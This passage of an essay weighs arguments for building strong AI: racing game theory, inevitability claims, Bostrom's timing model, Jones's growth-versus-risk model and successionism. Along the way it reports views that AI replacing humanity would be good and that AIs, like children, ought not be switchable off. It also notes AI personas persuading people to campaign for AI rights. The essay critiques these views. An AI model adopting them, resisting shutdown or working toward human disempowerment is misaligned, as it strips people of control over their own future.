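If B goes slowly, A does better by racing (64 against 45). If B races, A still does better by racing (40 against 16). B is in the same position, so both race and get 40 each. They would have got 45 each if both had gone slowly, and by racing they have doubled the risk to everyone else. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

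Racing is the best choice here because a developer that races alone gets so much, 80 of the 100. If it got less than 56.25, A would prefer to go slowly as long as B did. At 55, for example, racing against a slow rival would be worth only 44.

Fear of catastrophe can have the same effect. Suppose each developer counts a catastrophe as a loss of 300 rather than as zero. Going slowly together is now worth 15 to each, and racing alone is worth 4, so neither wants to start a race. But if B is already racing, A gets −20 by racing too and −44 by holding back. A would therefore join a race it would not have started, and it might begin racing because it wrongly believed that B had.

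A would join because the risk is already 20% and a second racer adds nothing to it. If joining raised the risk above about 27%, A would do better to hold back, even though the other side would still be racing. Someone who argues that "they will do it anyway" therefore has to show that joining would not raise the risk much.

### What an agreement would need

In the original table, a promise to go slowly would not be enough, because each developer could still gain 19 by breaking it while the other kept it. The agreement has to make cheating visible early enough for the other developer to respond.

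Suppose B starts racing as soon as it discovers that A has cheated, which reduces A's result from 64 to 40. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, cheating is worth on average

40*d* + 64(1 − *d*)

If *d*, the chance of being caught, is above about 79%, cheating gives A less on average than the 45 it gets by keeping the agreement. If a cheat who was caught also had to pay a penalty of 20, inspectors would need to catch only about 43% of cheats. With or without the penalty, the agreement would give each developer 45 instead of 40. Anyone who races only because a rival would otherwise win should therefore welcome an agreement that both sides can check.

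Inspectors would have a harder job in practice. Rendall and colleagues see two key questions: whether such an agreement could be verified, and whether states would accept the monitoring it required. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would give inspectors far more to watch.

They are more hopeful about sharing safety research, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the example, research that halved the risk of racing would raise each racer's result from 40 to 45, as much as the agreement would, but the incentive to race would remain.

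### Why inevitable does not mean welcome

Like an asteroid impact, strong AI could be both inevitable and catastrophic, so its inevitability alone is no reason to hurry.

Barnett and colleagues also give a separate reason for full automation, which they say would bring enormous wealth, cures that greatly extend people's lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. But this is the least developed part of their essay. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply from a writer who mostly accepts technological determinism, complains that it is a paragraph and a half of possibilities with no evidence.

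Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett guessed there was a 1 in 3 chance that wages would fall below subsistence level, the minimum needed to stay alive, within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. Mechanize has argued that people could live on investments, government payments or charity instead. But Barnett admitted in the same article that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and that strong AI might then be bad for them. Someone who thinks both outcomes are possible needs to explain why the good one is more likely, and the claim that strong AI is inevitable doesn't explain that.

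Even if strong AI is certain to arrive, people may be able to choose when and how. An aircraft that has run out of fuel will come down, but the pilot can still steer for a field instead of a town. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology they cannot prevent. Ten extra years could be enough to test safety methods, give citizens a share in the profits from the machines, or agree on who may command them. Governments would have to weigh these possible benefits against the deaths during the delay from diseases that strong AI might have cured.

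Barnett and colleagues also cannot consistently recruit engineers to speed up strong AI while telling them that their choices make no difference. If strong AI would arrive on the same day without a particular engineer, she cannot make it come sooner by joining Mechanize, and her only reasons to join are personal ones such as her salary. If her work would make it come sooner, the date depends partly on what people like her choose, and she shares responsibility for the results.

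Drago calls their view "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved. He thinks it appeals to people because it relieves them of blame, and he compares "the incentives made me do it" to the excuse of following orders. He also doubts that leading researchers are easy to replace, since Meta reportedly had to offer one of them about $1.5 billion. Drago also has a commercial interest, through his company, Workshop Labs, but his point about responsibility holds regardless. A person who helps do something harmful isn't excused merely because someone else was willing to do it.

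### How belief in inevitability can help cause it

When depositors believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, which may cause even a sound bank to fail. Belief in an AI race could work the same way. In the example with a feared catastrophe, A and B would both go slowly if they trusted each other, but each would race if it expected the other to.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), published some months before the Mechanize essay, traces how people came to see a transformation by technology as certain. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared that machines would inevitably bring about a "singularity", a point beyond which human affairs could not continue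 as before. He thought it was more certain that this would happen than how. Ten years later he added that the competitive advantage would be so great that people would do anything to get there first. Kurzweil traced an accelerating trend back to the Big Bang and called the singularity humanity's "destiny". More recently Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the future as "unstoppable".

Fisher and Severini distinguish these claims of certainty from the more modest view that a transformation is likely. Anyone who claims certainty must be sure that machines can be truly intelligent, that the long-term patterns of history will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Fisher and Severini cite research suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. By late 2026, AI had improved so much that it was easier to accept that machines can be truly intelligent.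 But even if strong AI is possible, that does not mean people must build it.

Their most important conclusion is that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because "enough powerful competitors" came to believe that it was. In the United States, this belief is widespread among the people with the most influence over AI. *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* contrasts academic specialists, who mostly think that societies shape their technologies, with public figures and computer scientists, who tend to present AI as fundamentally out of control.

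Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that Mechanize's argument ignores the possibility that humanity will become better at coordinating. He accepts that it is not very good at this now, but he sees a contest between people building technology to help others coordinate and people trying to make human labour worthless as fast as possible. He suspects that people who have staked their careers on the second project will find it hard to see that they have a choice.

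Kulveit may be right about their motives, but the argument could still be sound. His hope also requires countries to learn to coordinate before strong AI arrives, and he offers little evidence that they will. Changing people's beliefs would not be enough either. In the original table, A and B race even when each is certain that the other will go slowly, because 64 is more than 45.

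## The argument that the benefits justify the risk

Barnett and colleagues say little about the benefits of strong AI. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Deep Utopia*, devotes most of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) to one possible benefit, saving people now alive from ageing and disease. He argues that this benefit often justifies even a high risk of extinction. Bostrom had long been a leading voice warning that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and he still thinks it might, so the paper shocked some of his admirers.

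### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom disputes the comparison critics often make between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette goes on living, so even a small risk is foolish. But people will still die if nobody builds superintelligence. About 170,000 die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within several decades.

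He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease. Without an operation, she can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of death each day. She might die during surgery, but if it works she will have many more years in better health. Her decision depends on how dangerous the operation is, how long she would live without it, and whether a better surgeon will soon be available.

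Bostrom is right that refusing to build superintelligence is not safe. But the choice differs from a patient's decision to have a risky operation, because she decides for herself and risks only her own life, while whoever launches a superintelligence decides for everyone.

### When would launching lengthen people's lives?

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. A launch either kills everyone at once or gives everyone a longer life. The model uses five quantities:

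- *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone.
- *m₀* is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence.
- *m₁* is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch.
- *q₀* is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
- *q₁* is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

Someone with a constant yearly chance *m* of dying lives for another 1/*m* years on average. Without a launch, people can therefore expect *q₀*/*m₀* quality-adjusted years. With a launch, they can expect (1 − *x*) × *q₁*/*m₁*. Launching gives them more if

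*x* < 1 − (*q₀* × *m₁*) / (*q₁* × *m₀*)

Bostrom puts the average remaining life at 40 years, so *m₀* is 1/40, or 2.5%. He supposes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. They would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the quality of life stays the same, the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence raised the average remaining life only to 60 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

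The first result follows from simple arithmetic, though it sounds absurd. A 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, which is more than 40. But it is debatable whether anyone should care only about the average. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the fraction of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. By the formula, a launch would then be worthwhile even if it were certain to kill 97 people in every 100 and give the other three 1,400 years each. Many people who would at least consider the gamble would find this monstrous. Each person has the same chance of surviving in both cases, so anyone who rejects only the second must care about how lives and deaths are shared out, as well as about the average.

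### How long should people wait?

People could also launch later, when safety research has reduced the risk. Waiting costs lives in the meantime. If *p₀* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, the launch time that gives people the longest lives on average is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p₀* (*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*) ]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

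Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The formula then amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year's work would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points, but during that year about 2% of people would die whom an immediate launch would, on average, have saved.

The table gives the best waiting times at this rate of progress, from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, except the first row's assumption that all years of life count equally.

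| | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People dislike risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting later years makes people more cautious, because most of the benefit of launching lies centuries away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as a year now. The 1,400 years then count as about 33 and the 40 years as about 18, so if the choice is to launch now or never, the threshold falls from 97% to about 44%.

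A better life after launch is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point, because people also lose more if they die before reaching it. With the same discount rate and rate of safety progress, they should wait while the risk is above about 34%, however good life after launch would be.

Bostrom also allows for people's dislike of risk. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether they die at once or live twice as long. Adding a mild degree of risk aversion, which he takes from studies in health economics, lengthens the waits in the cases above by a year or two.

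He finds that waits of more than a few years make sense only when the starting risk is high and safety work is neither very fast nor hopelessly slow. Very fast safety work soon gives people a safe machine, and if the work is very slow, most of those now alive will die before waiting does much good. But the results are sensitive to the assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% and safety work that removes only 1% of the risk each year, people should launch at once if all years count equally, but wait 29 years if the discount rate is 3%.

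The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. This is because the model spreads the risk evenly, while most people die late in life. If the death rate were 0.75%, the reasoning that gave 19% would favour waiting until the risk was about 6%. A starting risk of 20% would take about 11 years to fall that far, compared with the 8 months in the table. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, since people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, but still much longer than 8 months.

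### Why go fast and then pause?

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two periods. In the first, nobody can build strong AI yet, and safety researchers have to rely on theory and weaker systems. In the second, strong AI exists but its makers have not released it, so researchers can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects the risk to fall very quickly for some weeks or months, quickly for about another year, and then more and more slowly.

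A year's delay loses about as many lives before strong AI is built as it does between building and release, so it is better to delay when a year's research reduces the risk more. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the risk is 20% and that a year's research removes a tenth of it before the AI is built but half of it afterwards. A year's delay before building would then leave a risk of 18%, while a year's delay afterwards would leave 10%. Bostrom therefore suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing strong AI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it.

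During the pause, the machine's makers would keep testing it and launch it only when the results were good enough. Bostrom's tests are crude. A machine with a 10% chance of causing catastrophe passes each test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time, so a single pass is weak evidence of which risk a machine carries. Repeated tests are better at exposing a machine that is almost certain to cause disaster.

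A pause would be difficult because a developer would have to stop just when it had most to gain by continuing. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to work on safety, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says any lead is now only a few months. Going faster before the pause might shorten leads further, and a developer with no lead might skip the pause. Bostrom is also wary of government-imposed pauses, because they could push the work into military programmes or become a permanent ban. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

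His plan is also better suited to a sudden disaster than to a gradual loss of power. If firms and governments replace people with ever better machines over many years, much of the damage might come before strong AI exists. A pause just before its release would be too late to prevent that.

### A long life without power

In Bostrom's formula, *x* covers only death. If people survived but lost all control of their affairs, the formula would count the launch as a success and could reflect their loss only as a lower *q₁*.

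The following calculation uses Bostrom's formula but is not his. It assumes that disempowerment makes every year of life after launch half as good as a year now.

| | 1,400 years after launch | 60 years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of life unchanged | Launch if risk is below 97% | Launch if risk is below 33% |
| Quality of life halved | Launch if risk is below 94% | Never launch |

In the 1,400-year case, the threshold falls only to 1 − 80/1,400, or about 94%. In the 60-year case, people would get the equivalent of 30 good years, fewer than the 40 they already expect, so launching would not be worthwhile even if it had no chance of killing anyone.

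Disempowerment matters little in the first case because the many years gained would make up for it. If launching carried no risk of death, people would be better off without superintelligence only if each year after the launch were worth less than a thirty-fifth of a year now. By this formula, someone could lose nine-tenths of what makes her life good and still be better off with the launch.

This result depends on counting distant years in full. With a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years count as about 33, and halving their quality reduces that to about 16. The 40 years people already expect count as about 18, so launching would leave them worse off even if nobody died.

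It is also doubtful whether freedom belongs in a measure of the quality of life. A lower *q₁* can represent the unhappiness of someone who hates being powerless. But in Pettit's sense a contented person with a kind master is still unfree, and a measure of how good her life feels would miss this. The formula also implies that enough extra years can make up for a loss of freedom. A person who would refuse to be a slave for any length of time would reject that exchange. She may think that a slave's life has some value but that nobody should accept slavery in order to live longer.

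Some outcomes might be worse than death, and a very long life would make them worse still. Suppose again that a launch kills nobody, but might give people 1,400 years as bad as life now is good. They should launch only if the chance of that is below about 49%. If those years were ten times as bad, the chance would have to be below about 9%. Bostrom thinks people could plausibly accept even a 100% chance of misaligned superintelligence, since such a machine might not kill everyone, but this is reassuring only if the survivors live well.

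### More money or more years?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighed economic growth against extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper that appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). In his simple model, society chooses how many years, *T*, to use an AI that raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* each year but also has a yearly chance δ of ending humanity. Society survives with probability e^(−δ*T*), and people's consumption grows by a factor of e^(*gT*). They should stop when

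*v* = *g*/δ

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so Jones puts *v* at 6. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another dollar.

How fast *v* rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. If γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, however much a person consumes. Jones assumes growth of 10% a year and tries two values for the yearly risk, which he says are "completely made up".

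| γ | Time using AI, at 1% yearly risk | Consumption | Total risk of extinction | At 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% | Stop at once |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% higher | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% higher | 2% | Stop at once |

If the yearly risk is 1%, *g*/δ is 10, so people keep using AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10. If the risk is 2%, *g*/δ is 5, and *v* is already above that. Doubling a risk that nobody can measure therefore changes the best choice from 40 years of AI to none, even for people who care a great deal about getting richer.

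When γ is 2, unlimited wealth would not justify much risk. On Jones's figures, a person's well-being is 6 now and can never exceed 7, so she should not accept more than about a 14% chance of death in return for infinite consumption. But Jones finds that large risks of extinction could be worth taking if AI greatly reduced mortality, because an extra year of life does not lose its value as people get richer. The argument for accepting a very high risk therefore depends mostly on AI's medical benefits.

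*Optimal Timing* and *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024), which extends Jones's work, both include safety progress, which Jones's simple model does not. In August 2025 Houlden reported that an error in the code for *‘The AI Dilemma’* had stopped it from finding the best pause in every case. The corrected code favours a pause for some settings.

Jones assumes that everyone consumes the same amount, so everyone gains from growth. But if most of the national income went to the owners of machines, as in the example of rising wages and a falling labour share, average consumption would be a poor measure of what most people received. Jones and Bostrom both point out that poor people have more reason to gamble, because they have less to lose and more to gain, but this is true only if the gains reach them.

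### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent every future generation from living. On a person-affecting view, a choice is good or bad only because of how it affects people who exist now or who will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts people who will exist only if humanity survives. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in this paper and considers only people who are already alive.

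On an impersonal view, if a hundred times as many people will live in the future as are alive today, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as saving everyone now alive. It would then be right to keep waiting while each further year of safety work reduced the risk from AI by more than the risk of extinction from other causes during that year. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile on such a view if they made extinction less likely. Delay would not always be right, however, because a superintelligence might also protect humanity from engineered diseases and war.

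Even a small concern for future people changes Bostrom's results. One reader of the online version suggested considering people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, which would lower the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

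Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, is angry that Bostrom considers only living people. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", a tactic in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Here the bold claim is that people should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that a particular moral view, which Bostrom need not hold, implies that they should. Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

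Bostrom told online critics that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it could be part of a more complicated view, and that philosophers can learn something by working out what each part implies. He had done this for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He also said that governments spend far more on their living citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future.

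This is a fair defence of the calculation, but a weaker one of the slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which most readers will take as advice. Häggström's charge is partly speculative, since he imagines a retreat that Bostrom has not yet made. But Bostrom does present surgery as the appropriate analogy for superintelligence, without saying that the analogy is appropriate only on one view of whose lives count.

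On the impersonal view, if humanity could have 10²³ descendants, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in ten trillion would be worth more than the lives of everyone on Earth. Many people find that as hard to accept as a 97% risk of death. They can reject both extremes and give future people some weight, as in the 10% example.

Bostrom's model also leaves out some of what living people want for the future. Many want their grandchildren to grow up, or humanity to continue after they are dead. Häggström guesses that an average person would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% risk that AI would kill everyone. He has no survey to support this, and people might answer differently if they were ill or had thought about it for longer.

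Bostrom says that an old woman might prefer a later launch for her granddaughter's sake, but the granddaughter might prefer an earlier one for her grandmother's. He thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. The wish for humanity to continue has no opposing wish to cancel it out. Bostrom replies that it belongs in a separate, impersonal analysis. However, people who exist now have this wish, so someone who cares only about existing people still has a reason to count it.

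### Who would get the cures?

Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would bring cures for ageing and that everyone would get them. He calls 1,400 years conservative because it ignores the possibility that superintelligence would also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. But the estimate is conservative only if ageing can be cured. If it can't, something like the 60-year case may be more accurate, and people would have much less reason to accept a high risk.

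The cures might also take time to reach people. Bostrom observes that new treatments from systems slightly weaker than strong AI would have to go through long clinical trials, but his model reduces death rates as soon as superintelligence arrives. Adding a delay would make little difference to the choice between launching now and never, since a ten-year wait would lower the 97% threshold only to about 96%.

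Unequal access matters more. Suppose only one person in ten gets the treatment and the rest live as long as they would have anyway. The average life after launch is then 176 years, and a risk of up to 77% is still acceptable under the formula. But nine people in ten would face that risk and gain nothing. A machine's owner, or a government that no longer needed its citizens, would decide who was treated. Bostrom's figures therefore depend on generosity or political pressure, and people may lose both as machines replace them.

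Old and sick people would gain most from an early launch, since they might not live to see a later one. Bostrom argues that if society gives priority to those who are worse off, it should launch sooner than his main results suggest. He rejects the opposite view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and loses little by dying. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. They valued staying alive even in poor health, but the researchers did not ask whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

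### Could other medicine make waiting cheaper?

Superintelligence may not be the only way to extend people's lives. If doctors could slow ageing without it, people could wait much longer for safe superintelligence and still live to benefit from it. Bostrom accepts this. In his example, if people became confident that the death rate from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI, and fewer people would die in that time than in ten years at present death rates. People could decide to wait before the treatments existed, as long as they had good reason to expect them.

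Bostrom also models a case in which death rates fall to the 1,400-year level as soon as strong AI becomes possible. The best pauses get longer, but not dramatically, because he expects most safety progress to come early and he discounts later years by 3%. With a 1.5% discount rate, the best pauses are sometimes much longer.

He does not estimate how likely such treatments are, which is an important gap because his main results assume that death rates stay the same until launch. When readers raised this, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but said it had been slow so far. He added that AI weaker than strong AI might speed it up, which he took as another reason to pause late.

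The hope of curing disease is also a reason to build medical AI first. A system that designs drugs would not have to run companies or advise governments, so people could use it without giving up control of either. If it could cure even some of the diseases of old age, people would have less to gain by rushing to build a machine that could do everything.

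## The argument that machine successors would be a good outcome

Bostrom's calculation counts human extinction as a complete loss. Some people who expect machines to take humanity's place disagree, because they think a future run by machines could be better than any that people would make for themselves. They can accept nearly all of the warning about strong AI, including that people will lose control for good, and reject only its conclusion that this would be a catastrophe. Writers on the subject call the replacement of humanity by machines succession, and those who welcome it successionists.

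### Moravec, Kurzweil, Sutton and Faggella

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was an early advocate of machine successors. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected machines to equal people within forty years. He thought that culture evolves, and that inventions since the printing press had sped this up. He wrote that the human race would in the end be "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny", but he did not mean this as a warning. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes a remark in which he called the machines "ourselves in more potent form" and said he was less alarmed than many others.

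Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines instead of giving way to them. He wrote about this in 1999, in the book where Joy found Kaczynski's passage, and again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *Sarah Bakewell on Posthumanism, Transhumanism* quotes his forecast that a "vastly expanded human intelligence (predominantly nonbiological)" will spread through the universe. Bakewell objects that Kurzweil, like those who would be content for humanity to disappear, treats humans in their current form as something to leave behind.

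Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, in 2025. He argued in a 2023 discussion, described in Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that giving advanced AI autonomy may one day be desirable and even necessary. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says people should embrace it with courage and pride. He compares AIs to children, and says no parent would want to be able to switch off a child for misbehaving. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes an essay whose author asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

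Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so much better than people that they would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium he held in New York in September 2025. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He thinks people should let AI carry the flame if it could carry it much further and have experiences better than any people can imagine.

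It is unclear how many people hold such views. Vox says the views are not fringe and reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, but it gives no figures, and some who attended may not hold them. Kulveit thinks people who build AI more often justify their work in other ways, for instance by saying that it is better if the good guys get there first. In a June 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun listed belief in a worthy successor as one of several motives she had found in the industry.

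### Three separate claims

Successionists often make three claims together:

- Machines will replace humanity as the leading form of intelligent life.
- People can become part of what replaces them.
- The result would be better than continued human rule.

Sutton combines the claims when he says, in Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), that the goal is to understand intelligence well enough "to create (or become) beings of greater intelligence". Creating such beings and becoming them are very different for the people concerned, because someone who becomes more intelligent is still there to enjoy it, unlike someone replaced by a more intelligent being.

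Whether machines will succeed humans is a question of fact. Moravec based his forecasts on the falling price of computing power and revised them several times. Moravec (1998) recalled that one of his early articles had implausibly called for spending billions of dollars on hardware for what might be a single humanlike machine. *Mind Children* predicted humanlike performance on a $10,000 personal computer in forty years, or by 2028. That forecast may prove roughly right about ability. But a machine as able as a person does not necessarily rule people, so predicting succession also requires an argument such as gradual disempowerment or technological determinism.

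Whether people can join their machine successors depends partly on what it takes for a person to survive. Suppose a machine scans a woman's brain and runs an exact copy. If she is still alive afterwards, the copy is something like her twin, and it is hard to see how her death would then turn the copy into her. Someone who thinks survival is only the continuation of memories and character would say that she lives on in the copy.

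Kurzweil's gradual merger avoids the problem of the twin, but the person could lose control to the machine. Suppose a person's brain and a machine attached to it each do half of her thinking at first, and the amount the machine does doubles every year. After ten years her brain does about 0.1% of the thinking. She may still be there, but whether she is in charge depends on whether the machine part has kept her aims. Merging also leaves out anyone who cannot or will not do it. A biologist at Faggella's symposium told Vox that only a select group would make the transition.

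### What the moral claim needs

If succession would be better than human rule, someone could welcome it even if no human survived. The argument has four premises:

1. Machines can have experiences, so their lives can go well or badly for them.
2. How much a life matters depends on what the life is like and not on the species of whoever lives it.
3. A world with more lives worth living, or with better ones, is a better world.
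4. There would be more or better lives if machines replaced people than if people stayed in charge.

Many people already accept something like the second premise, because they think it wrong to torture a dog. *Science and Speciesism* reports that only a minority of ethicists have explicitly defended speciesism, a bias in favour of one's own species. In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism for wanting people to stay in control. But opponents of speciesism ask only that comparable interests get equal consideration. If machines can suffer, people and machines should take each other's suffering into account.

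The third premise fails on a person-affecting view, because machines lose nothing if nobody builds them, but it is much harder to reject on an impersonal view. Someone who wants to prevent extinction for the sake of 10²³ descendants has to explain why those descendants must be human. If machines could have equally good lives in greater numbers, the same reasoning would imply that a future with machines in our place would be better.

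The fourth premise gets the least defence, although the case for replacing people depends on it. If machines spread through the galaxy, they would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth to people. The first three premises are a reason to create happy machines and let them flourish, which people could do without disappearing. A successionist might answer that people in charge would never allow it, and would keep conscious machines as servants. That worry is serious, but it supports giving machines rights or a share of power, and would justify replacing people only if people could not learn to share power.

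### Would machines experience anything?

Searle's doubts about machine minds could be decisive in judging whether machine successors would be a good outcome, though they did not matter to whether people would come to depend on machines. If the machines felt nothing, then even if they were brilliant mathematicians, a galaxy full of them would contain no lives that went well for anyone.

In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander hopes that consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, in which case anything clever enough to outcompete people would be at least as conscious as they are. But consciousness might belong to only a few kinds of information processing. He also wants successors to be clearly distinct individuals. A company can run a million copies of one model, and it is unclear whether these would be a million lives or one life repeated.

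Asking machines if they have feelings would not settle the question, because a model that has learned from human writing can describe grief or joy whether or not it feels either. Kulveit points out that some personas of ChatGPT 4o have already persuaded people to campaign for AI rights, without necessarily having made any progress in moral philosophy. A more capable system would be more persuasive, so its success in convincing people would be even weaker evidence that it was right.

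One researcher at Faggella's symposium did not think the machines' experiences were essential. He told Vox that the human spirit would in some sense live on in AIs because they learn from human text. The same is true of a library, but nobody thinks a library would be an adequate replacement for its readers.

Other successionists make consciousness a condition. Faggella thinks humanity should give way to machines only if they are conscious. The cosmologist Martin Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone to a new form of intelligence, and the title of Faggella's 2025 interview with him gives his view as "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside".

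A successionist could also argue that even a small chance that the machines are conscious is enough to justify replacing people. Suppose, using invented figures, that a future that people run is worth 1, and a future that machines run is worth 100 if they are conscious and nothing if they aren't. Replacing people is then worth more on average if the chance of consciousness is above 1%.

However, the same figures are a reason to wait. If the machines' future would last ten million years, a century of research into whether they are conscious would shorten it by one part in 100,000. Waiting, and then replacing people only if the machines proved to be conscious, would be better on average unless the chance of consciousness was already above 99.9%. This assumes that a century of research would answer the question and that nothing would destroy humanity in the meantime.

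### Does evolution show what is good?

Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in "cosmic evolution", according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, bases his argument on thermodynamics. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, he argues that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it into entropy (roughly, disorder), and that people should help this happen.

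Even if Verdon is right about the physics, his advice does not follow from it. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy very efficiently, but that gives nobody a duty to start one. Evolution produces bad outcomes, such as parasites, as well as good ones. A process that favours whatever spreads best will favour machines that suffer, or feel nothing, if they spread better than happy ones. Page therefore needs a reason to think machine successors are desirable, beyond the claim that they are natural.

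In his abstract, Sutton makes a similar jump from the view that AI is the inevitable next step to the conclusion that people should embrace it. He could repair the argument by saying that the universe has so far moved from dead matter to life and from life to minds, and that each step added something valuable. But the argument would then depend on the value of minds. If the next step added nothing valuable, its place in the sequence would be no reason to welcome it.

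Futurism accuses successionists of contradicting themselves, because they treat humanity as expendable yet assume that intelligent, conscious beings have an important place in the universe. This is unfair to Faggella, who can consistently think that consciousness is precious and that people are only one of the things that can have it. Kulveit's remark that every genocidal ideology has claimed to understand "the arc of history" is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't refute anyone who argues from the value of conscious lives instead of from history.

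### Williams on favouring human beings

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of human partiality in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay on the treatment of animals. He agrees with successionists that human beings have no special importance to the universe, but he thinks the same is true of everything else, because there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. On this view, people who favour human beings need only claim that humans matter more to us, not that they matter more to the universe.

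If that is right, it undermines Faggella's invitation to stop thinking about chromosomes and ask "the cosmic questions". On Williams's view, anyone who says it is simply better for the universe to contain superior minds is bringing back the cosmic point of view under another name.

Williams answers the obvious objection that racists could say the same about race. He says people who had to defend racism or sexism rarely thought "he's black" or "she's a woman" was reason enough, so they made up false claims about intelligence or character to support it. "It's a human being" works as a reason by itself. Rescuers who are told there are people in a burning building do not ask how rational or self-aware those people are. Peter Singer, the philosopher who popularised the term speciesism, would judge how serious a killing is by such qualities, assessing individuals case by case. Williams asks why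 those qualities should be morally relevant when being human is not.

Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than people at running peaceful societies. They have found that they need to be in charge, so they will painlessly remove human prejudices and some of humanity's cultural peculiarities. Some people would collaborate on principle and others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea that everyone already uses. It normally goes unnoticed because no other creature on Earth can argue back.

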